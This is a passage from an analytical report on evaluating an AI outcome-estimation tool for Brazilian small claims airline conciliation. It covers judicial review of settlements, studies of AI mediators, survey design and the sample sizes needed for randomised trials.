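The lawyer mentions that he has already run the program and got R$6,000, so the conciliator shows everyone the figure. The conciliator explains that it is an estimate for a delay like hers without the funeral, and that the program can't calculate what the funeral would add. The conciliator then opens the three most recent judgments on missed funerals and weddings, as the court's fixed rule requires. They awarded R$8,500, R$10,000 and R$12,000. The conciliator doesn't announce that her claim is worth R$10,000.

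The lawyer phones the airline and returns with an offer of R$7,000, which she accepts. The amount is a little above her minimum and well within what the airline should be willing to pay.

The lawyer might have replied that the judge could disbelieve her about the funeral. If there were an even chance of that, a win would bring her R$8,000 on average, and the settlement range would be R$5,300 to R$6,400. The original offer would still have been too low. If the airline had refused to go above R$4,800, the right result would have been no agreement, and the code protects a conciliator who lets a hearing end without one.

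The conciliator logs a case code, the program's version, the two sets of answers, and "shown with warning: family event not on form". The entry leaves out the offers and everything else the parties said. The developers could use a year of such entries to find out which questions are missing from the form. If conciliators record family events in one hearing out of 20, the form needs a question about them.

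### What the judge can check

If the passenger had accepted R$4,800, the judge would probably have approved the agreement, because the sum is ordinary for a ten-hour delay and the written terms would not mention a funeral. Confidentiality prevents the conciliator from telling the judge what the parties said.

A Brazilian judge who approves a settlement generally checks its form and legality. The parties must have the capacity to settle, the airline's representative must have authority to bind it, and the terms must be lawful and clear enough to enforce. Judges don't usually ask whether one side could have got more, since people are free to make a poor bargain.

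Judges do sometimes refuse to approve agreements. In the Maringá hearing that ended in agreement, the parties wanted to waive their right to appeal so that the deal would take effect sooner. The conciliator advised against this because the judge responsible rejected agreements containing such a waiver. Sabo and Rover criticise the judge's practice as a violation of party autonomy. The hearing also shows that conciliators learn what a judge will refuse and tell the parties, so a judge who regularly questioned uninformed agreements could change what happens in hearings.

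The judge's approval matters more in a small claims court because Law 9.099 allows no appeal against it. The agreement is also hard to undo later. Under Article 849 of Brazil's Civil Code, a settlement can be annulled for fraud, coercion or an essential mistake about the person or thing in dispute, but not for a mistake of law about the points the parties disputed. A passenger who settled because she trusted a low estimate would probably struggle to establish any of these grounds.

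The judge therefore needs slightly more than the terms of the agreement. With both parties' consent, the conciliator could attach a one-page sheet stating whether the parties saw an estimate, what it was, whether each had a lawyer, and whether an important fact was missing from the form. On the last point, the conciliator would answer only yes or no, without disclosing the fact. If the talks failed, the judge who decides the case would never see the sheet.

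| Possible sign of an uninformed or unfair agreement | What the judge could do |
|---|---|
| The sum is below the bottom of the range, and the claimant had no lawyer | Ask her whether she knew the range and why she accepted less |
| The sheet says that a fact was missing, but the sum is at or below the middle estimate | Ask whether she understood that the estimate left the fact out |
| She gives up claims that she never filed, such as one for a lost suitcase | Ask the parties to limit the waiver or confirm it expressly |
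| The airline pays in travel credit that expires soon | Check that she can use it and that she knew she could ask for money |
| The terms set no payment date | Send the agreement back for correction |

None of these signs is proof, since an agreement for R$2,500 may be sensible if the passenger's case is weak or she needs the money this week. A two-minute call is usually enough for the judge to find out whether she knew what she was giving up, and the judge can make it without calculating a fair amount.

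Under the CNJ's rules, the coordinating judge of a conciliation centre both supervises the conciliators and approves the agreements they produce, and each approval improves that judge's statistics. This arrangement weakens the judge's check on the agreements. For cases already in court, the rules also allow the original judge to approve the agreement. A court that uses estimates could have the original judge do so when the claimant has no lawyer, or have a second judge review a sample of agreements.

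### Which parts of the role software can perform

Some researchers have gone further and let software do part of the mediator's own work. In *LLMediator*, Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023) describe a prototype that does this at three levels. It can reword a party's angry message, and the party may then send, edit or ignore the new version. It can draft a message for the mediator from the last ten messages in the conversation, following any instructions the mediator adds. It can also step into the conversation by itself. The researchers consider this last function risky and want considerable study before anyone uses it. Their evaluation consists of examples, so it shows that the functions work but not that they help people settle.

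*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with people on 50 invented disputes. The model and the people each chose from a list of 13 kinds of intervention, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information or suggesting a break. Each then wrote a message to carry out the interventions that the people had chosen. Evaluators who didn't know whose work they were judging rated the model's choices as equal to or better than the people's in 62% of cases, and its messages in 84%. But neither the evaluators nor the people compared with the model had any experience of mediation.

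The reasons for the ratings are more useful to a court than the percentages. Evaluators marked people down for proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault. In one dispute, B had posted A's picture on social media and refused to delete it. The human message told B to remove the picture because keeping it up without A's consent was illegal. The model suggested that B post a different picture that both would find funny, and the evaluator preferred this. The model's message is more tactful, but if A has a legal right to have the picture removed, it doesn't inform A of that right, and a Brazilian conciliator has a duty to keep people informed about their rights.

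In a newer experiment with live negotiations, described in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, played by GPT-4o, wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. The mediator was either GPT-5 or a person hired online, and some disputes had no mediator.

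| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% |

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI mediator produces more settlements. The AI did calm the sellers, whose negative emotion fell from 0.24 before its messages to 0.18 after them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The human mediators' messages made no significant difference. Another language model rated the emotions, and its ratings of anger agreed only moderately with human ratings.

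The AI also suggested a trade-off, such as a refund in return for deleting a review, at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, the AI's disputes tended to end with more combined value, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side privately cared about each issue, which a conciliator normally can't. An airline claim also leaves less room for trade-offs because the parties are mostly arguing over one sum, though they can also bargain over travel credit, quick payment or an apology.

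Together, the experiments support using software to soften messages, draft terms and list possible trades, with the conciliator reading everything before it goes out. They didn't test the tasks that decided the funeral case, such as asking about a vague phrase in a clerk's summary or waiting while someone searches her phone for a death notice. Sabo and Rover have proposed a fully virtual hearing, in which software agents represent the parties according to preset instructions and another agent acts as conciliator. Nobody would then waste an afternoon when one side doesn't turn up. But the passenger's agent could mention the funeral only if she had known beforehand that it mattered and put it in the instructions.

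## Finding out whether court staff and parties accept and trust the tool

The hearing procedure works only if conciliators are willing to use the program, and the estimate helps a passenger only if she trusts it about as much as it deserves. Courts usually study such attitudes with a questionnaire. The Concil-IA team's questionnaire got very favourable answers, but only eight people replied, and most of the questions were about how easy the program was to use.

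### Ease of use, willingness, trust and fair treatment

A survey about an outcome estimate can measure four different attitudes. People can score high on one and low on another:

| Attitude | What it means in a hearing | How it can differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | People fill in the form correctly and understand the result | A clerk finds the form simple but thinks the sums are wrong |
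| Willingness to use | A conciliator opens the program, or a party asks for it | A conciliator opens it only because the coordinating judge expects it |
| Trust in the figure | People believe the estimate and act on it | A passenger relies on the figure although the form confused her |
| Sense of fair treatment | A party thinks the conciliator listened and treated both sides alike | A passenger rejects the figure but feels she had a proper hearing |

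Researchers call fair treatment of this kind procedural justice. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites earlier research showing that people obey the law partly because they see it as procedurally just. A passenger who feels dismissed by the use of a computer may think less of the court even if she received a good sum.

Trust is hard to measure by asking about it. The radiologists who thought less of advice labelled as AI relied on it just as much as on unlabelled advice. A court therefore needs to record what people do with the figure as well as their opinion of it.

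### The eight answers about Concil-IA

The team linked to its questionnaire at the bottom of the program's web page. The questionnaire asked for six scores from 0 to 5, and had a list of topics for marking any confusing questions and a space for comments. The eight participants were the UFSC court's presiding judge, clerks from the judge's chambers and "other members of society". They answered anonymously, after a test that involved no real conciliations.

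| What people scored | Average out of 5 | Points lost out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the questions | 4.75 | 2 |
| Organisation of the questions | 4.50 | 4 |
| Comfort of use for conciliators | 4.75 | 2 |
| Expected effectiveness in real hearings | 4.75 | 2 |
| Overall experience | 4.88 | 1 |

The right-hand column follows from the averages, since eight people could give at most 40 points. If everyone used whole numbers, seven people must have given the overall experience a 5 and one a 4. The team also asked people to score the liability form but published no separate result.

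In the abstract of its final article, the team gives a higher range, from 4.8 to 5.0, for clarity, organisation, comfort and effectiveness. Rounding could explain a 4.8 where the detailed result is 4.75, but not for organisation, which scored 4.50. None of the detailed results reaches 5.0, which would require full marks from all eight people. The abstract may rest on a different set of replies, or it may be wrong, so the detailed results are safer to quote.

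The abstract also describes the participants as conciliators and court staff, but the list of participants doesn't mention conciliators, although some of the "other members of society" may have been conciliators. This matters most for the comfort score, because the team asked people to answer "as a conciliator". A judge or a clerk can imagine running a hearing with the program, but a conciliator with 20 minutes and two impatient parties might answer differently.

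#### What the team asked about

The scores for clarity and organisation measure ease of use, and the score for comfort measures willingness. The effectiveness score doesn't necessarily measure trust, because the team asked whether the *format* of the program's answer would be effective in a real hearing, and someone could give that a 5 while doubting every sum. The team didn't ask whether people believed the estimate or whether a party would feel fairly treated, and the participants weren't negotiating claims of their own.

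The most useful result came from the list of confusing questions, where two participants expressed doubts about the delay questions. A court that looked only at the clarity score of 4.75 would have missed these doubts. The comments were also useful. People mainly suggested adding more factors so that the program could cover more cases, so some of them may have noticed facts it leaves out.

#### How much eight answers can show

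Suppose none of the eight had objected to the tool. If a share p of all future users would object, the chance that eight randomly chosen users include no objectors is:

(1 − p)⁸

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 31%. With eight favourable answers, a court can therefore be 95% confident only that no more than about 31% of conciliators would object. The delay questions confused two people out of eight, and the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of about 60% for the share who would be confused.

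With 29 answers and no objections, the upper limit would fall to 10%, and with 59 it would fall to 5%.

Even these limits assume that the eight people were a random sample of future users who answered independently, which they weren't. The court had helped to develop the program, and the clerks work for the judge who also took part. People who test a new tool are often more interested in it than their colleagues. The questionnaire was a reasonable way to find faults in a prototype, but the team goes too far in treating the scores as confirmation that the court has accepted the tool for real hearings.

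### Parties' reactions in Sabo's hearings

Sabo reports favourable reactions to the older UFSC model from people with real claims. She observed conciliation hearings, showed the parties the possible judgments and gave them a voluntary, anonymous questionnaire. The abstract of her thesis doesn't give the number of hearings or replies, so a court should check those numbers and the wording of the questions in the thesis before relying on the result.

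These reactions are more relevant than the eight scores because these people had something to lose. But the setting favoured positive answers, since the researcher who had built the model was in the room and parties who disliked it could leave the questionnaire blank. Parties might also have appreciated getting any information from a court that had previously given them none. That is a good reason to provide information, but it doesn't show that they believed the figure.

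The good reception can be reconciled with the resistance to unexplained or disappointing estimates that Sabo and colleagues later described. A passenger can be glad to see a prediction and still refuse to settle for it. Parties who heard good news may also have filled in the questionnaire more often than those who heard bad news. Sabo and colleagues don't report how often the resistance occurred, so it may have come from a few memorable hearings.

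A court can learn more by also recording whether the estimate was above or below what the party expected. If only disappointed consumers resist the estimate, the explanation of the figure may not be the main problem. There is a stronger case for improving the explanation if consumers also doubt estimates that are higher than they expected.

### Experiments on human and automated decisions

In two experiments, Chen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people consider a court with an AI judge less fair than one with a human judge. The US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023) describes three of the scenarios: a consumer's claim for a refund on a damaged camera, a decision on bail before trial, and a sentence for manslaughter. In all three, the consumer or defendant lost.

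Chen and colleagues found that people rated a human judge as fairer than an AI judge. The difference shrank when the AI judge gave the party a hearing or when its decision was easier to interpret. They conclude that, in some circumstances, people see a robot court as no less fair than a human one.

Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy also looked for the reasons behind the lower ratings. They found that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the difference, while the opportunity to tell one's side of the story accounted for only 2%. Even so, a hearing made the AI judge look fairer. One possible explanation is that people want a hearing partly because they expect a judge who has listened to get the facts right.

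If this applies to outcome estimates, a party's trust in the figure and her sense of fair treatment would affect each other. A passenger who thinks the program misunderstood her delay may also feel that the court treated her badly. Asking her what the form left out could help with both, provided the conciliator then uses her answer.

The experiments concern decisions that bind the party, whereas the passenger can refuse an estimate. *Can Computers Be Fair?* (Sela, 2018) is closer to conciliation because it covers automated and human-run processes in online mediation as well as arbitration. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite it among the evidence that people's views of AI depend on who controls the outcome. Sela also sets out a framework for judging how technology affects procedural justice and proposes an evaluation instrument that a court could consult before writing its own questions.

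#### A human in the process reassures people too easily

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), three of whom also ran the robot court experiments, tested an arrangement closer to the one in a small claims court. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, 7,651 people evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

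The difference in perceived fairness disappeared when there was a human reviewer, even one who barely examined the recommendation. Chen and colleagues call the resulting danger "human-washing", in which a nominal check by a person makes a faulty algorithm look legitimate.

A conciliation hearing has two such people, the conciliator who presents the estimate and the judge who approves the agreement, so parties may report fair treatment whether the conciliator spent ten minutes checking the answers or just read the figure off the screen. If parties respond as the participants in the experiment did, a court can't use a high fairness score to show that its human oversight works. Green warned that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable to the agencies that adopt them, and this experiment suggests that it may reassure the public in the same way.

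The human reviewer reassured some groups more than others. The difference disappeared among White and conservative participants but only shrank among Black liberals. These groups don't closely match the users of a Brazilian court, but the result is still a reason to report fairness scores separately for different kinds of claimant, because a good average can hide a group that remains doubtful.

### What professionals and the public report in surveys

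Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite a survey of dispute resolution professionals that Eidenmueller, McLaughlin and Eidenmueller published in 2024. Respondents strongly supported an online platform for communicating with the court and the other parties, rating it 3.94 on average, and rated online filing and case management 3.89. They rated using AI "to assist case handling and decision-making" only 2.18, which the researchers describe as weak opposition.

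That wording combines two different uses. A mediator might welcome software that schedules sessions and object to software that recommends a result, but the survey allowed only one answer for both. An outcome estimate falls between the two, so the 2.18 figure can't show what these professionals would think of it.

The same research found that British legal practitioners' use of AI tools across different functions more than doubled between 2019/2020 and 2022/2023. Use and approval can therefore change independently. Some conciliators who tell the presiding judge that they dislike the estimate may still be looking at it before the hearing.

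Judges have raised objections beyond accuracy. In a 2023 analysis of judges' comments on tools that assess a defendant's risk, Fine, Le and Miller found worries about a lack of deliberation, voice and procedural fairness. A more accurate model wouldn't remove these worries, but a conciliator who asks about missing facts might, at least partly.

People seem to trust machines with some kinds of legal work more than others. In a study that Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe, people thought "robot lawyers" could collect data and predict cases but couldn't show empathy or creativity. In another study, on technology in Chinese justice, 87.7% of respondents thought that machine learning would make legal outcomes more certain, including people who preferred a human. Estimating a judge's award is the sort of task that people expect a machine to do well, so they may be as likely to trust the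 tool too much as too little.

People also respond differently to advice when they know its source. In experiments covered by the same review, Schneiders and colleagues found that people who didn't know where legal advice came from were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. When they knew that a lawyer had written the advice, they relied more on the lawyer. Parties may therefore react differently if a conciliator mentions R$6,000 without saying that a program produced the figure than if the conciliator shows them the screen. The court needs to record whether the conciliator disclosed the source.

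Tavares (2023) designed a survey closer to this setting, on resistance to AI in Brazilian judicial conciliation. It used a scale of resistance to change and separate forms for staff of a regional labour court, law students and the general public. The separate forms make sense because a clerk and a claimant face different risks. But a person's general resistance to change is a poor guide to the merits of a particular tool, because people who dislike all new technology may still have good reasons to distrust this estimate, while enthusiasts may overlook its faults.

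### Why acceptance doesn't show that the estimate is accurate

Parties who settle can't check whether an estimate was accurate, because their case never produces an award to compare with it. A passenger who settles can judge the figure only by whether it looks plausible and whether she likes it. Parties can judge more directly whether a form is clear or a conciliator polite, because they experience both.

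A model can even become more popular by becoming less accurate. Suppose 100 passengers see accurate estimates. Sixty of them see an estimate at least as high as they had hoped, and 90% of this group approve of the tool. The other 40 are disappointed by their estimate, and 30% of them approve, so 66 of the 100 passengers approve in total.

The developers then add R$1,000 to every estimate. Twenty of the disappointed passengers now see a figure that meets their hopes, and they approve as often as the others who do:

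| | Accurate estimates | R$1,000 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers whose hopes the estimate meets | 60 | 80 |
| Approvals among them | 54 | 72 |
| Disappointed passengers | 40 | 20 |
| Approvals among them | 12 | 6 |
| Total approval | 66% | 78% |

Approval rises by 12 points because the estimates are wrong. If the court had used the survey to choose between the two versions, it would have picked the inaccurate one. Some of the newly satisfied passengers would then refuse reasonable offers.

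Airlines could distort the result in the opposite direction. Their lawyers know enough to recognise a model that underestimates awards, and they might approve of it. A court that finds much higher trust among airlines than among passengers should recheck the model's average signed error to see whether its estimates are too low.

#### When high trust is a warning

People's trust should depend on how often the estimate is right. By the bargaining measure described earlier, probably only 50% to 60% of Concil-IA's estimates are close enough to be useful. If 95% of passengers say they are sure the figure is about right for their own case, many of them must be mistaken.

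High trust is most worrying when it is the same for good and bad estimates. The test with 20 invented files, six of which contain a bad estimate, can measure this with little extra work. The court asks each conciliator to rate from 1 to 5 how far they trust each estimate. Here are two possible results:

| Conciliators | Average trust in the 14 good estimates | Average trust in the 6 bad ones |
|---|---|---|
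| Group A | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Group B | 4.1 | 2.3 |

Of the two groups, only Group B can protect a passenger, because it notices when something is wrong with the estimate. Group A's trust is almost unrelated to the estimate's quality, but a court that looked only at overall trust would still prefer Group A.

The court's records can also show other warning signs. It is a warning if conciliators stop withholding the figure while family events and other missing facts turn up as often as before, or if nobody corrects an answer on the form for three months even though the delay questions confused two of the first eight users. Steadily rising trust is also a warning if the model has stayed the same, because the conciliators may just have got used to it.

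Low trust isn't a good sign in itself. Conciliators who distrust every estimate equally are no better at telling good estimates from bad than those who trust them all, and passengers lose the benefit of the accurate ones.

### A better questionnaire

Brazilian courts can start from CNJ's *Satisfaction Survey Conciliation* (2013). Parties mark on the form whether they brought the claim or are defending it, then answer "yes", "no" or "in part" to questions such as whether the attempt to reach an agreement was worthwhile and whether they felt pressured. Both questions are worth keeping, and the one about pressure is especially important where a figure on a court's screen might make an offer look official.

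The form also has spaces for the date, the room and the names of two conciliators. CNJ promises confidentiality, but in a small court these details could narrow an answer down to a few hearings. A random code, with the key held outside the conciliation centre, would let the court compare answers without letting conciliators find out who complained.

*Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies* (2022) describes an Italian project that tested a prototype meant to help judges. Its survey is a useful model for separating the questions. Participants saw an invented defence document and the decision that the model predicted. They were asked separately whether the case was well presented, whether its information was sufficient and plausible, and how far they agreed with the decision. Another part of the survey covered the three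 most informative factors according to SHAP. A third presented three counterfactuals and asked how confident participants were in them and how useful such a feature would be.

With separate answers about the explanation and the result, researchers can see whether someone likes the first but rejects the second. But agreement with a prediction is only an opinion, and an invented case has no judgment to check it against. A court could improve on this design by using finished cases and hiding the award until people have answered.

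A party at a real hearing would need about five minutes to answer the following questions. The court would first have to test the questions on a few people without legal training.

| When | Question | What the court learns |
|---|---|---|
| Before the estimate | If the passenger wins, how much do you think the judge will award? | The party's own expectation |
| After the estimate, before any offer | How much do you think so now? | How far the figure changed it |
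| After the estimate, before any offer | In 10 successful cases like this one, how many awards would fall outside the range? | Whether the party understood the uncertainty |
| After the estimate, before any offer | How sure are you that the middle figure is about right for this case, from 0 to 10? | Trust in the figure |
| After the hearing | Did any question on the form confuse you? Which one? | Ease of use |
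| After the hearing | Was something important missing from the form, and could you explain it to the conciliator? | Missing facts and the chance to be heard |
| After the hearing | Did you feel pressure to settle? If so, from the conciliator, the other side or the figure? | Fair treatment |
| After the hearing | What would have happened if you had refused the last offer? | Whether the party knew she could go on to the judge |
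| After the hearing | In another dispute, would you want to see an estimate like this? | Willingness to use |

The two questions about the award measure reliance directly, because they show how far the passenger's answer moved towards the estimate. The court can compare this movement with her stated trust. It can also check whether people's answers move less when an important fact is missing from the form, as they should.

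With an 80% range, the correct answer to the question about 10 successful cases is two. A passenger who answers "none" has taken the range for a guarantee. A passenger who believes that refusing the last offer would have ended her case has misunderstood something even more important, and the conciliator should correct this while it can still affect her decision. The court could therefore also ask her just before she signs whether refusing the offer would end her case.

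The answers are as confidential as anything else said in the conciliation, so the court needs the parties' express consent and must keep the forms out of the case file. Someone other than the conciliator should hand out and collect the forms, and read the questions aloud to anyone who needs it.

Conciliators can only guess whether they would feel comfortable with the tool, so it is better to ask how often they opened it in their last ten hearings, when they last withheld the figure, and what they do when they disagree with it. The court can check the first two answers against the program's log. Because the coordinating judge supervises the conciliators, someone from outside the centre should collect their replies and report only totals.

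### Whom to ask, including those who refused to settle

The easiest time to hand out a questionnaire is when the parties sign an agreement, but it is also the worst, because only people who settled would receive it. People who refused to settle are more likely to have disliked the estimate, and they are the majority in most small claims courts.

Suppose the court shows the estimate in 200 hearings, and 70 end in a settlement. Among the claimants who settled, 90% felt fairly treated. Among the other 130, only 50% did. The true figure for all 200 is 64%, but the court may see something quite different:

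| How the court collects replies | Replies | Share who felt fairly treated |
|---|---|---|
| Only from claimants who settled | 70 | 90% |
| From everyone who chooses to reply (60% of those who settled, 20% of the others) | 68 | 75% |
| From all 200 claimants | 200 | 64% |

The court can partly correct the middle result by weighting each group by its share of the hearings. Since 35% of the hearings ended in a settlement, the corrected figure is 0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 50%, or 64%. This works only if the claimants who refused to settle and returned the form resemble those who refused and didn't return it. To check, the court could telephone 20 or 30 randomly chosen people who didn't return the form and ask them three of the questions.

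A workable plan would cover these groups:

- **Claimants who settled**, with separate results for those with and without a lawyer.
- **Claimants who refused**, including anyone who left before the end of the hearing.
- **Airlines' representatives and lawyers.** The same lawyer may attend 50 hearings, so the court should count companies and people as well as forms. Otherwise one enthusiastic lawyer could look like 50 satisfied users.
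- **All conciliators and clerks**, including those who never open the program. Their reasons for avoiding it may be more useful than another high score from a regular user.

To estimate a percentage to within about 10 points either way, the court needs roughly 100 replies from each group it wants to report separately. With 50, the margin is about 14 points. The UFSC court's 1,861 airline judgments over thirteen years come to about 140 a year, which gives a rough idea of how many of these claims go on to a judge. If half of those claimants replied, one court would need nearly a year and a half to collect 100 replies. Several courts could collect them sooner by sharing a questionnaire, as long as each one also looked at its own results.

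For small groups, such as disabled passengers or people who had trouble reading the screen, interviews would be more useful than percentages. Ten interviews can show what went wrong, though not how common the problem is.

After the judge has decided, the court should again contact the claimants who refused to settle. By then they know both the estimate and the award, whereas claimants who settled never learn what the judge would have awarded. A passenger who turned down R$4,800 and then won R$10,000, or nothing, has a much better basis for judging the tool than she had on the day of the hearing. The court can ask each claimant how sure they now are that the estimate was useful, and compare the answer with the size of the error in their case. If trust after judgment is no lower among people whose estimates were badly wrong than among the rest, even hindsight hasn't helped them judge the figure,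 and the court should give their approval very little weight.

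## Trying the tool in real hearings and watching its effects

A court can use questionnaires to learn how people feel about the estimate. To learn how the estimate affects them, the court has to compare hearings that use it with similar hearings that don't, and follow both groups until the money is paid.

### Why a higher settlement rate isn't enough

Suppose 100 passengers have hearings without the estimate and 100 similar passengers have hearings with it. Each has a 70% chance of winning R$6,000 from the judge, and going on costs R$300, so those who don't settle end up with R$3,900 on average. The estimate is too low, and the airline benefits:

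| | Without the estimate | With the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers who settle | 20, for R$4,500 each | 30, for R$3,000 each |
| Passengers who go on to the judge | 80, with R$3,900 on average | 70, with R$3,900 on average |
| Average for all 100 | R$4,020 | R$3,630 |

The settlement rate rises by half, but the average passenger loses R$390. The court has to average the amounts received by all claimants in each group, including those who received nothing, to detect this loss. Comparing settlements with judgments within one group would mislead, because passengers who settle may have weaker claims than those who refuse.

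The court should therefore measure several things besides the settlement rate:

| Measure | How to collect it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Amount received | Settlement or award for every claimant, less her costs | Whether passengers gain or lose overall |
| Settlements against comparable judgments | Judges value a sample of settled claims without seeing the agreed sum | Agreements far below what the claim was worth |
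| Payment | A check 30 days after the due date | Money that never came, or travel credit that nobody could use |
| Time | Days from filing to payment | Whether settling really was faster |
| Regret | A call after six months: "Would you sign again?" | Problems the claimant couldn't see on the day |
| Lawyers | All of the above, with separate results for claimants with and without one | Gains that go only to people who already had help |
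| Departures from the figure | The conciliator notes whether any sum they suggested was outside the range | Whether conciliators still use their own judgement |

How long the court waits before asking about regret matters, because a passenger who settles on Tuesday knows little more by Friday, but after six months she may have heard what someone else on the same flight received. The court should ask both groups, since some people would regret any settlement.

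A yes or no is enough to record whether the conciliator departed from the estimate, and it keeps the sums discussed in the hearing out of the records. If one hearing in 20 involves an important fact that the form leaves out, 100 hearings in which no conciliator departed from the estimate or withheld it would suggest that conciliators are just reading it out.

### How many hearings a trial needs

In a randomised trial, chance decides which hearings use the estimate. The two groups then differ only by luck in their claims, conciliators and airlines. The number of hearings needed in each group depends on the size of the effect the court wants to detect:

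n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the settlement rate without the estimate and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the 5% level, which means that a useless tool would appear to have an effect in only one trial out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 20% to 30%:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

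The trial needs about 580 hearings in total, or 290 in each group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

The amounts passengers receive are harder to study than settlement rates. If awards varied as much as in the group's 2023 data and passengers had a 70% chance of winning, the amounts would have a standard deviation of about R$4,110. Detecting an average difference of R$1,000 would take about 265 hearings in each trial group, but detecting the R$390 loss in the example would take about 1,740. With 290 hearings in each group, the organisers would probably detect the ten-point rise in settlements but miss the loss, and might report a success.

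The UFSC court decides about 140 airline claims a year. If a fifth of its airline hearings end in a settlement, it holds about 175 a year, and even the smaller trial would take more than three years there. Twenty courts of that size could complete the larger trial in about a year.

### Assigning hearings, days or conciliators

Deciding separately for each hearing whether to use the tool needs the fewest cases, but an airline's lawyer may see an estimate at two o'clock and use it at twenty past in a hearing without one. Assigning whole days to run with or without the tool prevents this. Assigning conciliators instead also prevents a conciliator who has seen 50 estimates from remembering the usual sums in hearings without the tool.

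Larger units have a cost, because hearings on the same day or with the same conciliator tend to end alike. The number of hearings has to grow by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of hearings in each unit and ρ measures how similar their results are. With an assumed ρ of 0.05, the 580 hearings become:

| What the court assigns | Hearings needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Single hearings | 580 | Figures leak from one hearing to the next |
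| Days with 8 hearings | About 780 | One airline's cases may all fall on the same weekday |
| Conciliators with 58 hearings each | About 2,230 | The trial needs nearly 40 conciliators |

Days are the most practical choice for most courts. The researchers in Mexico City also switched from single cases to days in their second phase. The court can deal with the weekday problem by drawing lots separately for Mondays, Tuesdays and so on.

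While anyone can open Concil-IA on the web, people in some of the comparison group's hearings will still use its figures. If this happened in a quarter of that group's hearings, a true ten-point effect would look like 7.5 points, and the trial would need about 535 hearings in each group instead of 290. The conciliator should ask both sides at the end of each hearing whether they consulted the program.

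Both groups need the same form, the same amount of time and the same question about missing facts. Otherwise the court could not tell whether a difference came from the figure or from ten more minutes of attention. The court should also count each hearing in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if the conciliator withheld the estimate. Moving those hearings to the other group would give that group more of the unusual claims and undo the random assignment.

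### Consent

The court should tell the passenger and the airline that it is testing the tool, what it will record, and that they can decline without any effect on the case. A university team would normally also need approval from its research ethics committee. A clerk should ask for consent before anyone at the hearing knows whether estimates will be used that day. Otherwise, people who hope to see an estimate might agree only on days with estimates, and the groups being compared would no longer be alike.

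Withholding the estimate from half the passengers is reasonable while nobody knows whether it helps them. That justification weakens as results come in, so someone outside the court should look at the amounts halfway through and be able to stop the trial early.

One airline's refusal to take part could remove a third of the hearings. The court would then learn only about companies that agreed, which are probably more willing to bargain.

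### What evaluations of online small claims systems found

Courts have more experience evaluating online procedure than outcome estimates. *Using ODR Platforms to Level the Playing Field* (2023) reviews studies of platforms such as Matterhorn, which Michigan's courts adopted from 2014, first for matters such as traffic violations. In Matterhorn's small claims version, the parties negotiate by text, sometimes with an online mediator. Cases on these platforms moved faster, far fewer people lost by default, and parties communicated more with each other and the court. Matterhorn's users also found the process fair and easy to understand. In traffic cases, differences between races and age groups were smaller with the online procedure, though the cause is unclear.

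The comparison groups consisted of other people without lawyers, so the results don't show that a platform makes up for the lack of a lawyer. Online procedure is also usually optional. People who choose it may be more comfortable with forms or more eager to finish, and either could account for part of the improvement.

Utah and British Columbia avoided that problem, but their approach made the effects harder to measure. Utah's pilot began in 2018 at the West Valley City court, which sent its small claims parties to an online chat with a facilitator before any trial. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took over most of the province's smallest claims in 2017. When everyone uses the new procedure, an evaluator has to compare the results with earlier years or other courts, where the claims and the economy may be different.

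None of these systems shows the parties a predicted award. *Using ODR Platforms to Level the Playing Field* compares today's platforms to an usher, who can show people to their seats but can't advise them whether to go in. The platforms' biggest gain, getting people to respond, would also matter less in airline claims, where the company rarely fails to appear. Schmitz and Zeleznikow do discuss early legal software that advised on likely outcomes and costs, and they describe it as very useful in promoting settlements. That is a general assessment, so a court would still need to run its own test of the tool.

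### When the law changes after training

Concil-IA was trained on judgments up to May 2024. On 26 November 2025, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court suspended many airline cases nationwide. The underlying appeal, Tema 1417, concerns whether the Consumer Protection Code or the Brazilian Aeronautics Code governs an airline's liability for delays caused by outside events. Azul, the airline in the case, had requested the suspension, according to the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Oficio Circular 50 2025 Tema 1417 STF* (2025).

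Reports that the court stopped all airline claims are wrong, though some judges acted as if it had. The justice in charge of the case, Toffoli (2026), in *Ofício Circular n° 18/2026*, noted that judges had been halting claims indiscriminately, even those about ordinary service failures. On 10 March he limited the suspension to four kinds of event in the aeronautics code:

- restrictions that air traffic control imposes because of bad weather
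- airport infrastructure that is out of use
- orders from the aviation authority or another public body
- a pandemic, or government measures arising from one

The event must also be unforeseeable and unavoidable. ContilNet Notícias' *Toffoli esclarece suspensão de processos contra aéreas por cancelamento de voos* (2026) explains that maintenance and crew problems are the airline's own risk, so claims based on them continue.

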